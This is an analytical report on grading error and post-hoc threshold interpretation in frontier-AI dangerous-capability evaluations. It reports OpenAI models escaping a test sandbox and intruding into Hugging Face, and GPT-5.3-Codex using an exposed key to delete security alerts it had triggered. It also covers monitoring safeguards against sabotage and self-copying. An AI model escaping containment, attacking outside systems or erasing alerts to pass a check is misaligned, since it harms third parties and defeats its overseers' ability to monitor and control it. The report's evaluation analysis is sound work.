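Adding weaker models to a panel of graders made the panel's errors less correlated, but it didn't always make the majority verdict more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones. On RewardBench, this mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Human labels remain the best way to find errors that models share, provided the human labelers don't make the same errors.

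### Which mistake is worse?

The effect of grading error depends on what the developer has to prove. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early arguments for a model's safety will rest mainly on inability, the claim that the model can't do what would make it dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) says that for such an argument, a red team, which plays the attacker, usually identifies ways to cause harm and designs tasks that a model would have to pass to carry them out. The developer then shows that the model fails the tasks even after being trained on them.

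When a developer has to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a false fail is the worse mistake because it makes the model look safer than it is. The developer needs high sensitivity and can tolerate some false passes. A false pass is worse, and specificity matters more, if the developer has to show that the capability is present, for example to sell the model as an automated tester of network defences. The same applies to a regulator that may restrict a model only after proving what it can do.

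Feng and colleagues' test can quantify the difference. They designed it to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, but the same arithmetic works for successful break-ins. With 200 tasks, the 100 labelled transcripts described above and a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion, the observed rate must be below about 14% to show that the true rate is under 15%, and above about 30% to show that it is over 15%. The score of 18% meets neither condition. It would therefore trigger safeguards under a rule that requires them unless the true rate is shown to be under 15%, as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard did for Astra, but not under a rule that requires them only if the rate is shown to be over 15%.

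Careful graders can pass or fail the same attempt at an ambiguous task, depending on which error they must avoid. Suppose the success definition says the model must "gain access to the marked file". In one attempt, the model obtains a working administrator password for the file server, but the run ends before it opens the file. A grader who must avoid missing a capability should pass this attempt, since a real attacker could log in a minute later, while one who must avoid overstating a capability should fail it because the model never reached the file.

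Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a reproduced success is strong evidence that a model can do something, while a run of failures provides almost no evidence about whether another method would have worked. Reproducing the success is essential because the grader in the example would record about 20 passes in 200 attempts for a model with no ability.

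Repeated failures can show that a capability is rare under the conditions tested. If a model succeeded 1% of the time, it would have only a 5% chance of failing 299 attempts in a row, so that many straight failures are good evidence of a lower rate. That assumes the grader notices every success. If it catches only one in five, the developer needs about 1,500 attempts for the same assurance. Much rarer events would require an impractical number of attempts, and Kaur argues that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their claims of finding no dangerous capability.

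### Do the errors multiply?

Grading is only one stage of an evaluation, and Caban proposes a simple way to combine it with the others. The model gives each of three stages a validity between 0 and 1: how well the tasks represent the capability (*V*₁), how closely simulated users resemble real ones (*V*₂), and how well the grader agrees with an independent reference (*V*₃). The validity of the whole evaluation is then at most

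*V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Values of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75 multiply to 0.39, even though none of them looks very bad on its own. Caban suggests not basing important decisions on an evaluation whose product is 0.50 or lower, and redesigning it if the product is 0.30 or lower.

Caban calls this formula a heuristic, "not a proved theorem", because it assumes that faults are independent. Suppose there are 100 tasks without simulated users, of which 70 are valid, and a grader judges 75 correctly. If the two faults are independent, 52.5% of the tasks will be both valid and correctly graded, as the formula predicts. But the share is 70%, above the supposed maximum, if all 25 grading errors fall on invalid tasks, and 45% if they all fall on valid ones. Caban expects shared biases to make the share lower than the formula suggests when one company's models do all three jobs. That is plausible, but faults that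 overlap on the same tasks can also leave a higher share valid and correctly graded than independent faults would.

The three numbers are also different kinds of quantity. *V*₃ is a measure of agreement such as kappa, so it depends on how common successes are. For the two graders with 5% error rates described earlier, with *V*₁ kept at 0.70 and *V*₂ at 0.75, the product would be 0.43 if half the attempts succeeded and 0.24 if one in 20 did. Whether the same graders passed Caban's test for a redesign would therefore depend on how capable the model was.

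*V*₃ is also undefined for graders that are simple programs, and Caban could not calculate the total for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. The formula is a fair warning that several modest faults can add up to a serious one, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a score of 18% is too high or too low.

### Three sources of error in one evaluation

For a threshold decision, it is more useful to know how far each choice moves the score. In the break-in example, suppose the strict definition requires the model to copy the file, and the model does so in 10% of attempts. A looser definition also accepts administrator access, which raises the true rate to 20%. Grader A is the one described so far. Grader B has the same 90% sensitivity but wrongly passes only one failure in 30. The table gives the expected scores.

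| Source of error | Range with 200 tasks | Range with 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (95% interval; strict definition, grader A) | 13–23% | 16–20% |
| Two success definitions (grader A) | 18–26% | 18–26% |
| Two graders (strict definition) | 12–18% | 12–18% |
| Both definitions and both graders | 12–26% | 12–26% |
| Both definitions and both graders, with sampling error | 8–32% | 11–28% |

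With 200 tasks, sampling error is larger than the error from the choice of definition or the choice of grader. The choice of definition overtakes it at about 350 tasks, and the choice of grader at about 630. Many dangerous capability tests, including ExploitBench and OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, are much smaller than that, so ambiguous wording doesn't explain all the error in their results. But scores under two definitions can differ by far more than eight points, as they did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench with partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring.

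With 200 tasks, the 15% threshold lies inside the sampling interval, so readers can at least see that the result is close. With 2,000 tasks, it lies outside the interval and the published result looks decisive, even though Grader B would still have put the model below the threshold.

### The case for worrying about elicitation instead

A critic could say that this focus on grading misses a larger source of error, which is poor elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools, training and enough attempts. If the developer does it badly, the score will be too low even if the grading is perfect. The correction formula can't fix this, because it only recovers the success rate of the attempts the model made.

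This view has good support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists unresolved objections to a safety case that relied partly on a model's inability to act stealthily. It gives a "high" rating to the possibility that tools, memory and accumulated context would add abilities the model lacked when tested, and only a "moderate" rating to the narrowness of one set of tests. These are judgements rather than measurements, but two results described earlier also support the view. GPT-5.5 did better on ExploitBench with occasional hints, and novices using AI models on a molecular biology test scored lower than the models did alone.

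Weak elicitation is probably a more serious problem than grading error when a developer claims that a capability is absent, because it always lowers the score, whereas grading error can raise or lower it. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin. In the example, a developer that suspected better tools could double the model's success rate would need to act at a true rate of 7.5% instead of 15%. Grader A would score a model with a true rate of 7.5% at 16% and a model with no ability at 10%, so the margin is hard to use without a better grader.

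El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a failed attempt may reflect an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up rather than a lack of ability. Suppose a model is told to copy a file but not where to save it, and the grader looks in only one folder. If the model guesses the wrong folder, an evaluator could record the failure as weak elicitation, a bad success definition or a grading error. Clearer instructions would fix the problem whichever label the evaluator chose.

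## What happens when a threshold is interpreted after the results are in?

A developer that has graded every task correctly still has to decide what its threshold means. OpenAI had to decide this for cybersecurity several times between February and September 2026, each time after it already had evidence of what the model could do.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was also the first to pass the indicative thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

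OpenAI's framework requires several protections for a model at this level, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to contain a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

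In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High ability in cybersecurity occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

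Both sides can find support in OpenAI's framework, which lists capabilities, risks and safeguards in neighbouring columns of a table. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, at the start of a sentence about models that could get past OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, with large-scale internal deployment as the only condition.

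In OpenAI's favour, the safeguards are meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the only risk in that row that comes from a misaligned model depends on autonomy. Models rated High in biology or self-improvement don't trigger misalignment safeguards in the table, which suggests that OpenAI tied the requirement to that risk. Elsewhere, the framework lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating, and it would be odd to mention autonomy if a High rating in cybersecurity were enough.

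The critics can answer that a requirement with one stated condition doesn't normally take a second one from the next column. Whoever wrote "for large-scale internal deployment" could have added "by models with long-range autonomy". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case, two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

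Another passage in the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If a model without autonomy needed no such safeguards, OpenAI would have little reason to list this claim. On this reading, OpenAI owed a report on misalignment but could have argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to do serious harm.

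The best evidence that the wording was ambiguous is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, when the framework was new. It lists misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for models rated High in cybersecurity, but a footnote adds that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". The commentary is harshly critical of OpenAI, so its author had no obvious reason to invent an excuse for the company. Calvin was probably wrong that the text had only one reasonable reading, but the ambiguity doesn't show that OpenAI's reading was right.

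### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed a reason to think the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

The evidence on the model's long-horizon autonomy was mixed. The security company Irregular tested the model on attacks that required planning over many stages and recovering from mistakes, and the model completed none of them. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own simulated networks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier,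 less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI chose a different burden of proof for each question, which is more revealing than any of these results. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of that capability. If OpenAI had also applied the cautious standard to autonomy, weak tests would have been a reason to require the misalignment safeguards, and if it had applied the lenient standard to cybersecurity, the model might not have been rated High.

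OpenAI could reasonably defend the difference as a matter of priorities. Its first concern was misuse by outsiders, for which it had spent months preparing safeguards, and it saw little sign of misalignment when it monitored internal use. Still, the precautionary rating triggered the protections OpenAI had ready but not the one it was still developing.

### What California's law adds

Under California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, this argument over wording could become a legal case. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company valued at $730 billion. Nolan quotes OpenAI as "confident in our compliance", while the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

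It's also unclear which document a court would enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names itself rather than the Preparedness Framework as the document that satisfies the California law. It uses the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also repeats much of the Preparedness Framework's wording for High and Critical, calling them Tier 2 and Tier 3. But it doesn't attach any particular misalignment safeguard to Tier 2. OpenAI instead promises to tailor its measures to the model and keep the remaining risk acceptable.

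If that document already applied in February, the Midas Project's legal claim was weaker than its claim that OpenAI had broken a promise. According to Gallagher, Anthropic made a similar division shortly before the law took effect, when it published a separate compliance framework that was much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as setting a very low floor. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. If he is right, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column before the release. The law gives developers a reason to clarify a rule early, but it doesn't stop them from choosing the meaning that favours them.

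### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) identified the models that escaped as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

OpenAI's framework rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

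- **The exploit condition:** the model can, "without human intervention", find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits "of all severity levels".
- **The attack condition:** given "only a high level desired goal", the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets.

A zero-day is an exploit for a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. When a model meets either condition, OpenAI is supposed to halt its development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

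Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several outside experts thought the models had crossed this line. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the prototype had met the Critical criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston agreed that the models had crossed the line on a plain reading, but he thought the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI might argue that the models had to demonstrate a more severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system.

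OpenAI has a good defence under the exploit condition, because one intrusion, however serious, can't easily show that a model can break into "many" critical systems or produce exploits at every level of severity. But the attack condition contains neither phrase, and OpenAI's own descriptions of the incident come close to matching it. OpenAI wrote in its first announcement that advanced models could exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems", and concluded in its August 26 technical report that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

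OpenAI could reply that the definition concerns what a single model can do, whereas this was a group effort. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 700 agents took part. For some of their work, they also had far more computing time than OpenAI's customers can buy. Neither point helps OpenAI's case much, because under the framework OpenAI is supposed to test for the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, and such an attacker could run many copies for a long time. It also doesn't help that no one instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, since they needed less direction than the definition allows.

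The outside experts therefore have the stronger case on the attack condition, at least for the prototype, which did most of the work. A single success is good evidence that a model can do something, and the definition concerns only what it can do.

### The prototype's missing rating

When Fortune asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI didn't answer directly and said it was conducting a review. On July 28, it promised to take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework after the review.

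On August 7, OpenAI wrote that "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High but not Critical. This answers the question for Sol, but it is unclear whether "previous models" includes the prototype. OpenAI had already built and tested the prototype, but it may have meant only models it had released.

In the technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the prototype as about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents, but doesn't give its Preparedness level there. OpenAI also brought in the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the incident. Forlini reports that OpenAI limited their work to the events of July 7 to 13, so their analysis was no substitute for a ruling on the threshold.

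On September 1, OpenAI said Astra was the first model it was designating as Critical. The prototype therefore had not received that designation, but it may still have had the ability.

OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, so the prototype's status as a research model doesn't explain the missing rating. A rating might have made little practical difference to the prototype, because OpenAI stopped training and running it on July 25. But a rating would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interprets its definition of Critical, just before the company had to apply the same definition to Astra.

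### Astra and the definition of Critical

On August 7, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had Critical ability, it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

In that announcement, OpenAI quoted both conditions almost exactly as they were written in April 2025. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but the designation used the old definition. The table compares that definition's wording with the evidence in the September 1 announcement.

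| Wording | Evidence for Astra | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| "many" systems | New flaws in one browser and one operating system; two more zero-days found during a benchmark | Does "many" count products or the machines that run them? |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | OpenAI calls both the browser and the operating system hardened | Is a browser a critical system? |
| "all severity levels" | Control of a computer through its browser; full administrator rights on the operating system | Do severe exploits imply the ability to build milder ones? |
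| "without human intervention" | Experts led the browser and operating-system tests | How much did they help? |
| "novel strategies" | Astra combined previously unknown flaws | Do new flaws make a new strategy? |
| "end-to-end" | An attack that runs from opening a web page to executing commands on the computer | Is taking over one computer a complete attack? |
| "only a high level desired goal" | No description of the instructions | What did the experts ask Astra to do? |

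The evidence is strongest on severity. Johnston had wondered in July whether OpenAI would require deep control of an operating system, and Astra came close to that by turning an ordinary user account into one with full administrator rights. A model that can do this can presumably build less damaging exploits too.

"Many" is harder to satisfy. The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came from flaws that were already public, so it isn't evidence about zero-days. OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data. It built a newer set of 20 flaws, but all of them were in V8, the JavaScript engine that ExploitBench also uses.

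OpenAI can answer that an exploit for a popular browser works on every computer with that version installed, so one product can mean many systems. It can also answer that hardened browsers are among the more difficult targets, so a model that can break one can probably break plenty of others. Both answers are plausible, but the first depends on reading "many" as a count of computers rather than products, and the second generalizes from two products. A different committee could have asked for more evidence.

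OpenAI can support "novel" by citing the framework's description of the risk, which gives operations involving new zero-days as an example. "End-to-end" is more doubtful. The browser attack was complete in that it ended with commands running on the computer, but an intrusion into a company usually continues from there to other machines and the data the attacker wants. The announcement gives no example of Astra carrying out an attack on that scale.

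### Which condition did Astra meet?

Astra had to meet only one of the two conditions, but OpenAI didn't say which one it had met in the September 1 announcement. OpenAI's summary for general readers follows the exploit condition, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI used very similar language in the overview of Astra's system card two days later.

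OpenAI's summary of the Critical threshold drops "of all severity levels" and replaces "without human intervention" with a phrase that would still allow an expert to help occasionally. Both changes make the threshold sound easier to reach. They were probably simplifications, since OpenAI printed the full definition further down, but someone who learned the threshold from the summary would apply a looser rule to the next model.

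The choice of condition also affects whether OpenAI's decisions about Astra and the July incident seem consistent. If OpenAI relied on the exploit condition, they are consistent, because the tests of Astra showed several kinds of severe exploit, while the incident arguably didn't show enough variety. If it relied on the attack condition, it is harder to see why tests on a browser and an operating system met the threshold when a real intrusion into a company had not led to the same designation. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by stating which condition it used.

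OpenAI also had to interpret its instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28, before the designation. A strict reader might call this a slowdown rather than a halt. OpenAI's best answer is that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, so work that already met them could continue.

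### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic faced a similar question over its threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on whether the rate of progress doubles. Its July 2026 revision excluded cases in which AI tools sustain progress without speeding it up.

The decision makes sense if the danger comes from AI improving too fast for society to adapt, because then the actual pace matters. It makes less sense if the threshold is supposed to detect what a model can do. Suppose human researchers are running out of easy discoveries and would make only a quarter of last year's progress alone, but AI tools keep the total at last year's level. The tools have quadrupled the researchers' output, yet the rate of progress hasn't doubled. The model would stay below the threshold because research had become harder, even though equally powerful tools would have crossed it in an easier year.

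Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped design the company's original policy, wrote that the old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

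In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. Gallagher treats this as evidence that companies abandon commitments that become inconvenient. The change may also have made Anthropic's assessments more honest, since a company can more easily admit that a model is dangerous when the admission doesn't oblige it to stop, but a threshold with weak consequences protects people less.

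Google's dispute was about whether its framework required new tests. In it, Google promised evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

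When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

More than doubling a score on puzzles looks like a material increase in performance, regardless of the underlying model. Google could reasonably argue that a higher score doesn't mean a model is better at building weapons. The additional tests may have fulfilled the promise, and publishing their results would have been the simplest way to show that.

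This kind of dispute can arise even when the rule sets a number. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it only chats. The model was clearly over the limit, so xAI's decision depended entirely on an exception for coding models.

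### Clarifying a rule, correcting it and moving it

People can't avoid interpreting some rules after the event, because nobody foresees every case. The difficulty is telling a fair interpretation from a change in the threshold. It helps to separate three things a developer might be doing:

- **Clarification** chooses between readings that the words already allowed.
- **Correction** repairs a rule or test that gave a result its designers can show to be wrong.
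- **Moving the line** changes the answer in a case that the old words had already settled.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex include a good example of a correction. In one simulated network, the model had to avoid setting off too many security alerts. It set off too many anyway, then found a key that the designers had accidentally left exposed and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed this mistake, the model failed the scenario, and OpenAI recorded it as a fail. Counting the original success would have raised the model's score from 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) to 13 (87%).

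Real intruders delete alerts too, so someone could argue that the original success was valid. But OpenAI described both what the model did and what OpenAI then changed, so a reader who disagrees can add the scenario back. This is much harder when a developer publishes only the result under its new interpretation.

An interpretation of a threshold deserves more trust if someone wrote it down before the results came in. OpenAI explained its reading of "in conjunction with" when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, before the Midas Project's accusation but after it had tested the model and decided on its safeguards. The earlier commentary shows that the wording was unclear, but not what OpenAI had meant by it. A dated draft or an internal memo from 2025 would have been much better evidence of that.

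A developer should have to give stronger reasons for a reading that reduces its duties than for one that adds to them. Courts often do something similar when they interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that wrote them. On that principle, OpenAI would have been required to have the misalignment safeguards in place in February, because it wrote the rule and had ten months to make it clearer.

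A single interpretation that favours the developer can't prove bad faith, because an honest interpretation also has to favour somebody. A pattern is more informative. The GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic, Google and xAI interpretations all favoured the developer, which would happen only one time in 16 if honest interpretations went for and against developers equally often. But these four cases aren't a fair sample, since a watchdog looks for broken promises and has little reason to list cases where a company was stricter than its rules required.

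A stricter reading of a threshold can also benefit the developer. Declaring Astra Critical added to OpenAI's duties, and the company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. But when OpenAI announced the designation on September 1, it said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. The designation was no longer an obstacle, and by announcing it OpenAI also told customers that Astra was exceptionally good at cybersecurity. The company's August 7 announcement that it couldn't rule out Critical ability is better evidence of caution, because it was then still putting the new controls in place.

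The developer should also report what the old reading would have required, much as medical researchers are expected to disclose a change in a trial's main outcome. OpenAI did fairly well on this in February. It quoted the disputed phrase, acknowledged the stricter reading and admitted that its internal monitoring would not have been enough for a formal report, so its critics could make their case largely from its own system card.

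A developer that believes in its reading of a threshold should keep to it when it becomes inconvenient, so the next case is a further check. In September, OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use given the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with the February reading, in which both abilities must be present, but it is weak support because a Critical model needs safeguards during development whether or not it is autonomous.

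Applied to the cases above, the tests give the following results.

| Decision | When the reading appeared | Effect on the developer's duties | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | At release, after testing | Reduced them | Clarification in its own favour |
| OpenAI: could not rule out Critical for Astra | Within days of the test results | Added to them | Precaution |
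| OpenAI: Astra is Critical | After further tests | Added to them | Clarification, with the deciding condition left unstated |
| Anthropic: steady progress doesn't meet the research threshold | In a revision of the policy | Reduced them | Clarification in its own favour |
| Google: earlier evaluations cover Deep Think | After a question from the Midas Project | Reduced them | Unclear without the later test results |
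| xAI: the limit on lying doesn't cover a coding model | Around a release one week after the limit | Reduced them | Moving the line |

The xAI case is the clearest because the model exceeded a numerical limit and the company relied on an exception after setting that limit. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is a closer call. Calling OpenAI's reading a "clarification" doesn't mean the decision was right, because a developer can choose a reading that its words allow and still leave a risk uncovered.

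Precaution can also be a form of reinterpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This protects people while the tests are uncertain, but the same label can then mean either that OpenAI believes a model has the capability or that it can't rule it out. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, whereas Astra became "Critical" because OpenAI believed it had the capability. Someone who compares the two ratings without reading the explanations could mistake a change in the standard of proof for a change in what the models can do.

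## Which remedies are required, and which of them work?

Most guidance on success definitions, graders and thresholds is voluntary. The European Union's guidance is backed by a law, but developers still choose most of the details.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for written reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues applied another, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, to ten popular tests of AI agents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, nine countries and the EU published their own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,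 Evaluation and Science.

| Document | Main requirement | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | State which scores would point to a dangerous capability, and "whether these ranges were defined before or after the evaluation was run" | No |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Give evidence of a language-model grader's "accuracy, self-consistency, and agreement with human" graders | No |
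| EU Code of Practice | Set risk tiers that "are measurable", add a safety margin, and report how each test was scored | Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duties are law |
| NIST draft | Follow set practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results | No |
| International network's guide | Use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, with automated scoring "validated against human judgements on a representative sample" | No |

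The UK AI Security Institute's July 2025 protocol covers elicitation experiments, so it is only indirectly relevant to grading. But four of the institute's researchers helped write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and the UK belongs to the international network.

These documents leave large gaps. The network's guide excludes tests of AI agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it would cover OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions but not ExploitBench, Active Site's trial or the decision that Astra was Critical. STREAM rates only how fully a developer reports its tests, so a developer can get full marks for a badly flawed test by describing it honestly.

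The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers can sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the rules. The Code requires measurable tiers but does not specify how precise they must be, and signatories can give their risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

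Other parts of the Code require more. Before release, a signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office how it scored each relevant test and supply at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If a bad scoring rule affected one attempt in 20, five random examples would include an affected attempt only 23% of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more.

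### How fully developers report their tests

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23, and at least one fully met eight.

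No developer combined all these practices in one place. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the three stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion, which is the most important criterion for guarding against reinterpreting results after the fact.

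Reed and colleagues picked companies with unusually detailed reports, so the average developer was probably doing worse. The researchers had also helped write STREAM, and found that applying it "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". Two analysts rated most tests independently, and a majority vote settled a few lasting disagreements.

Their comparison also showed that one definition of success hid a model's progress. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement in virology. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI hadn't ignored this recommendation, because SecureBio published it only after OpenAI's report.

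Reporting has since improved in at least one respect. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives an indicative threshold beside each biology score, so readers can see which results would have counted against the model.

### Fixing the criteria before the test

A developer that writes down its success definition and threshold in advance gives up the chance to pick whichever reading gives the result it prefers. Suppose three definitions are all defensible, and each has an even chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the three results were independent, a developer choosing afterwards would find at least one definition that puts the model below the threshold 87.5% of the time. Real definitions overlap, so the figure would be lower, but it couldn't fall below 50%.

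AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says one benefit of the Code is that developers have to decide, before a release is near, which capability levels are unacceptable. They can still update their frameworks, but they must log what changed and why.

Medicine has tried this remedy for much longer. Journals expect researchers to specify a trial's outcomes before it starts and to disclose any changes. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their prespecified outcomes. They found discrepancies that called for a correction letter in 58 trials (87%). On average, the trials reported 76% of their primary outcomes correctly and added about five undeclared new outcomes each. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

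Specifying outcomes in advance therefore didn't stop researchers from switching them, even in journals that had endorsed reporting rules against switching. COMPare had no comparison group of trials without prespecified outcomes, so it can't show whether switching would have been worse without advance specification. But the record of the original outcomes let outsiders catch the switches.

In AI testing, that benefit depends on someone outside the company having a copy of the criteria. STREAM gives full credit for a statement of whether the developer registered its interpretation publicly or with a credible third party, and it allows later changes if the developer acknowledges them. Writing the criteria down is easy, but if a criterion turns out to be bad, the developer has to either keep it or admit in public that it changed the rule.

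### Publishing a score for every reasonable definition

An evaluator can usually apply a second definition to saved transcripts without running the model again. METR did this with its three treatments of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some changes need a new run, as with the virology test, where the two versions require different kinds of answer.

The main benefit is that readers can see whether an ambiguity matters. Someone who saw only Astra's refusal-adjusted scores would know that it passed OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test and failed ProtocolQA, but not that the first result depended on how refusals were treated and the second did not.

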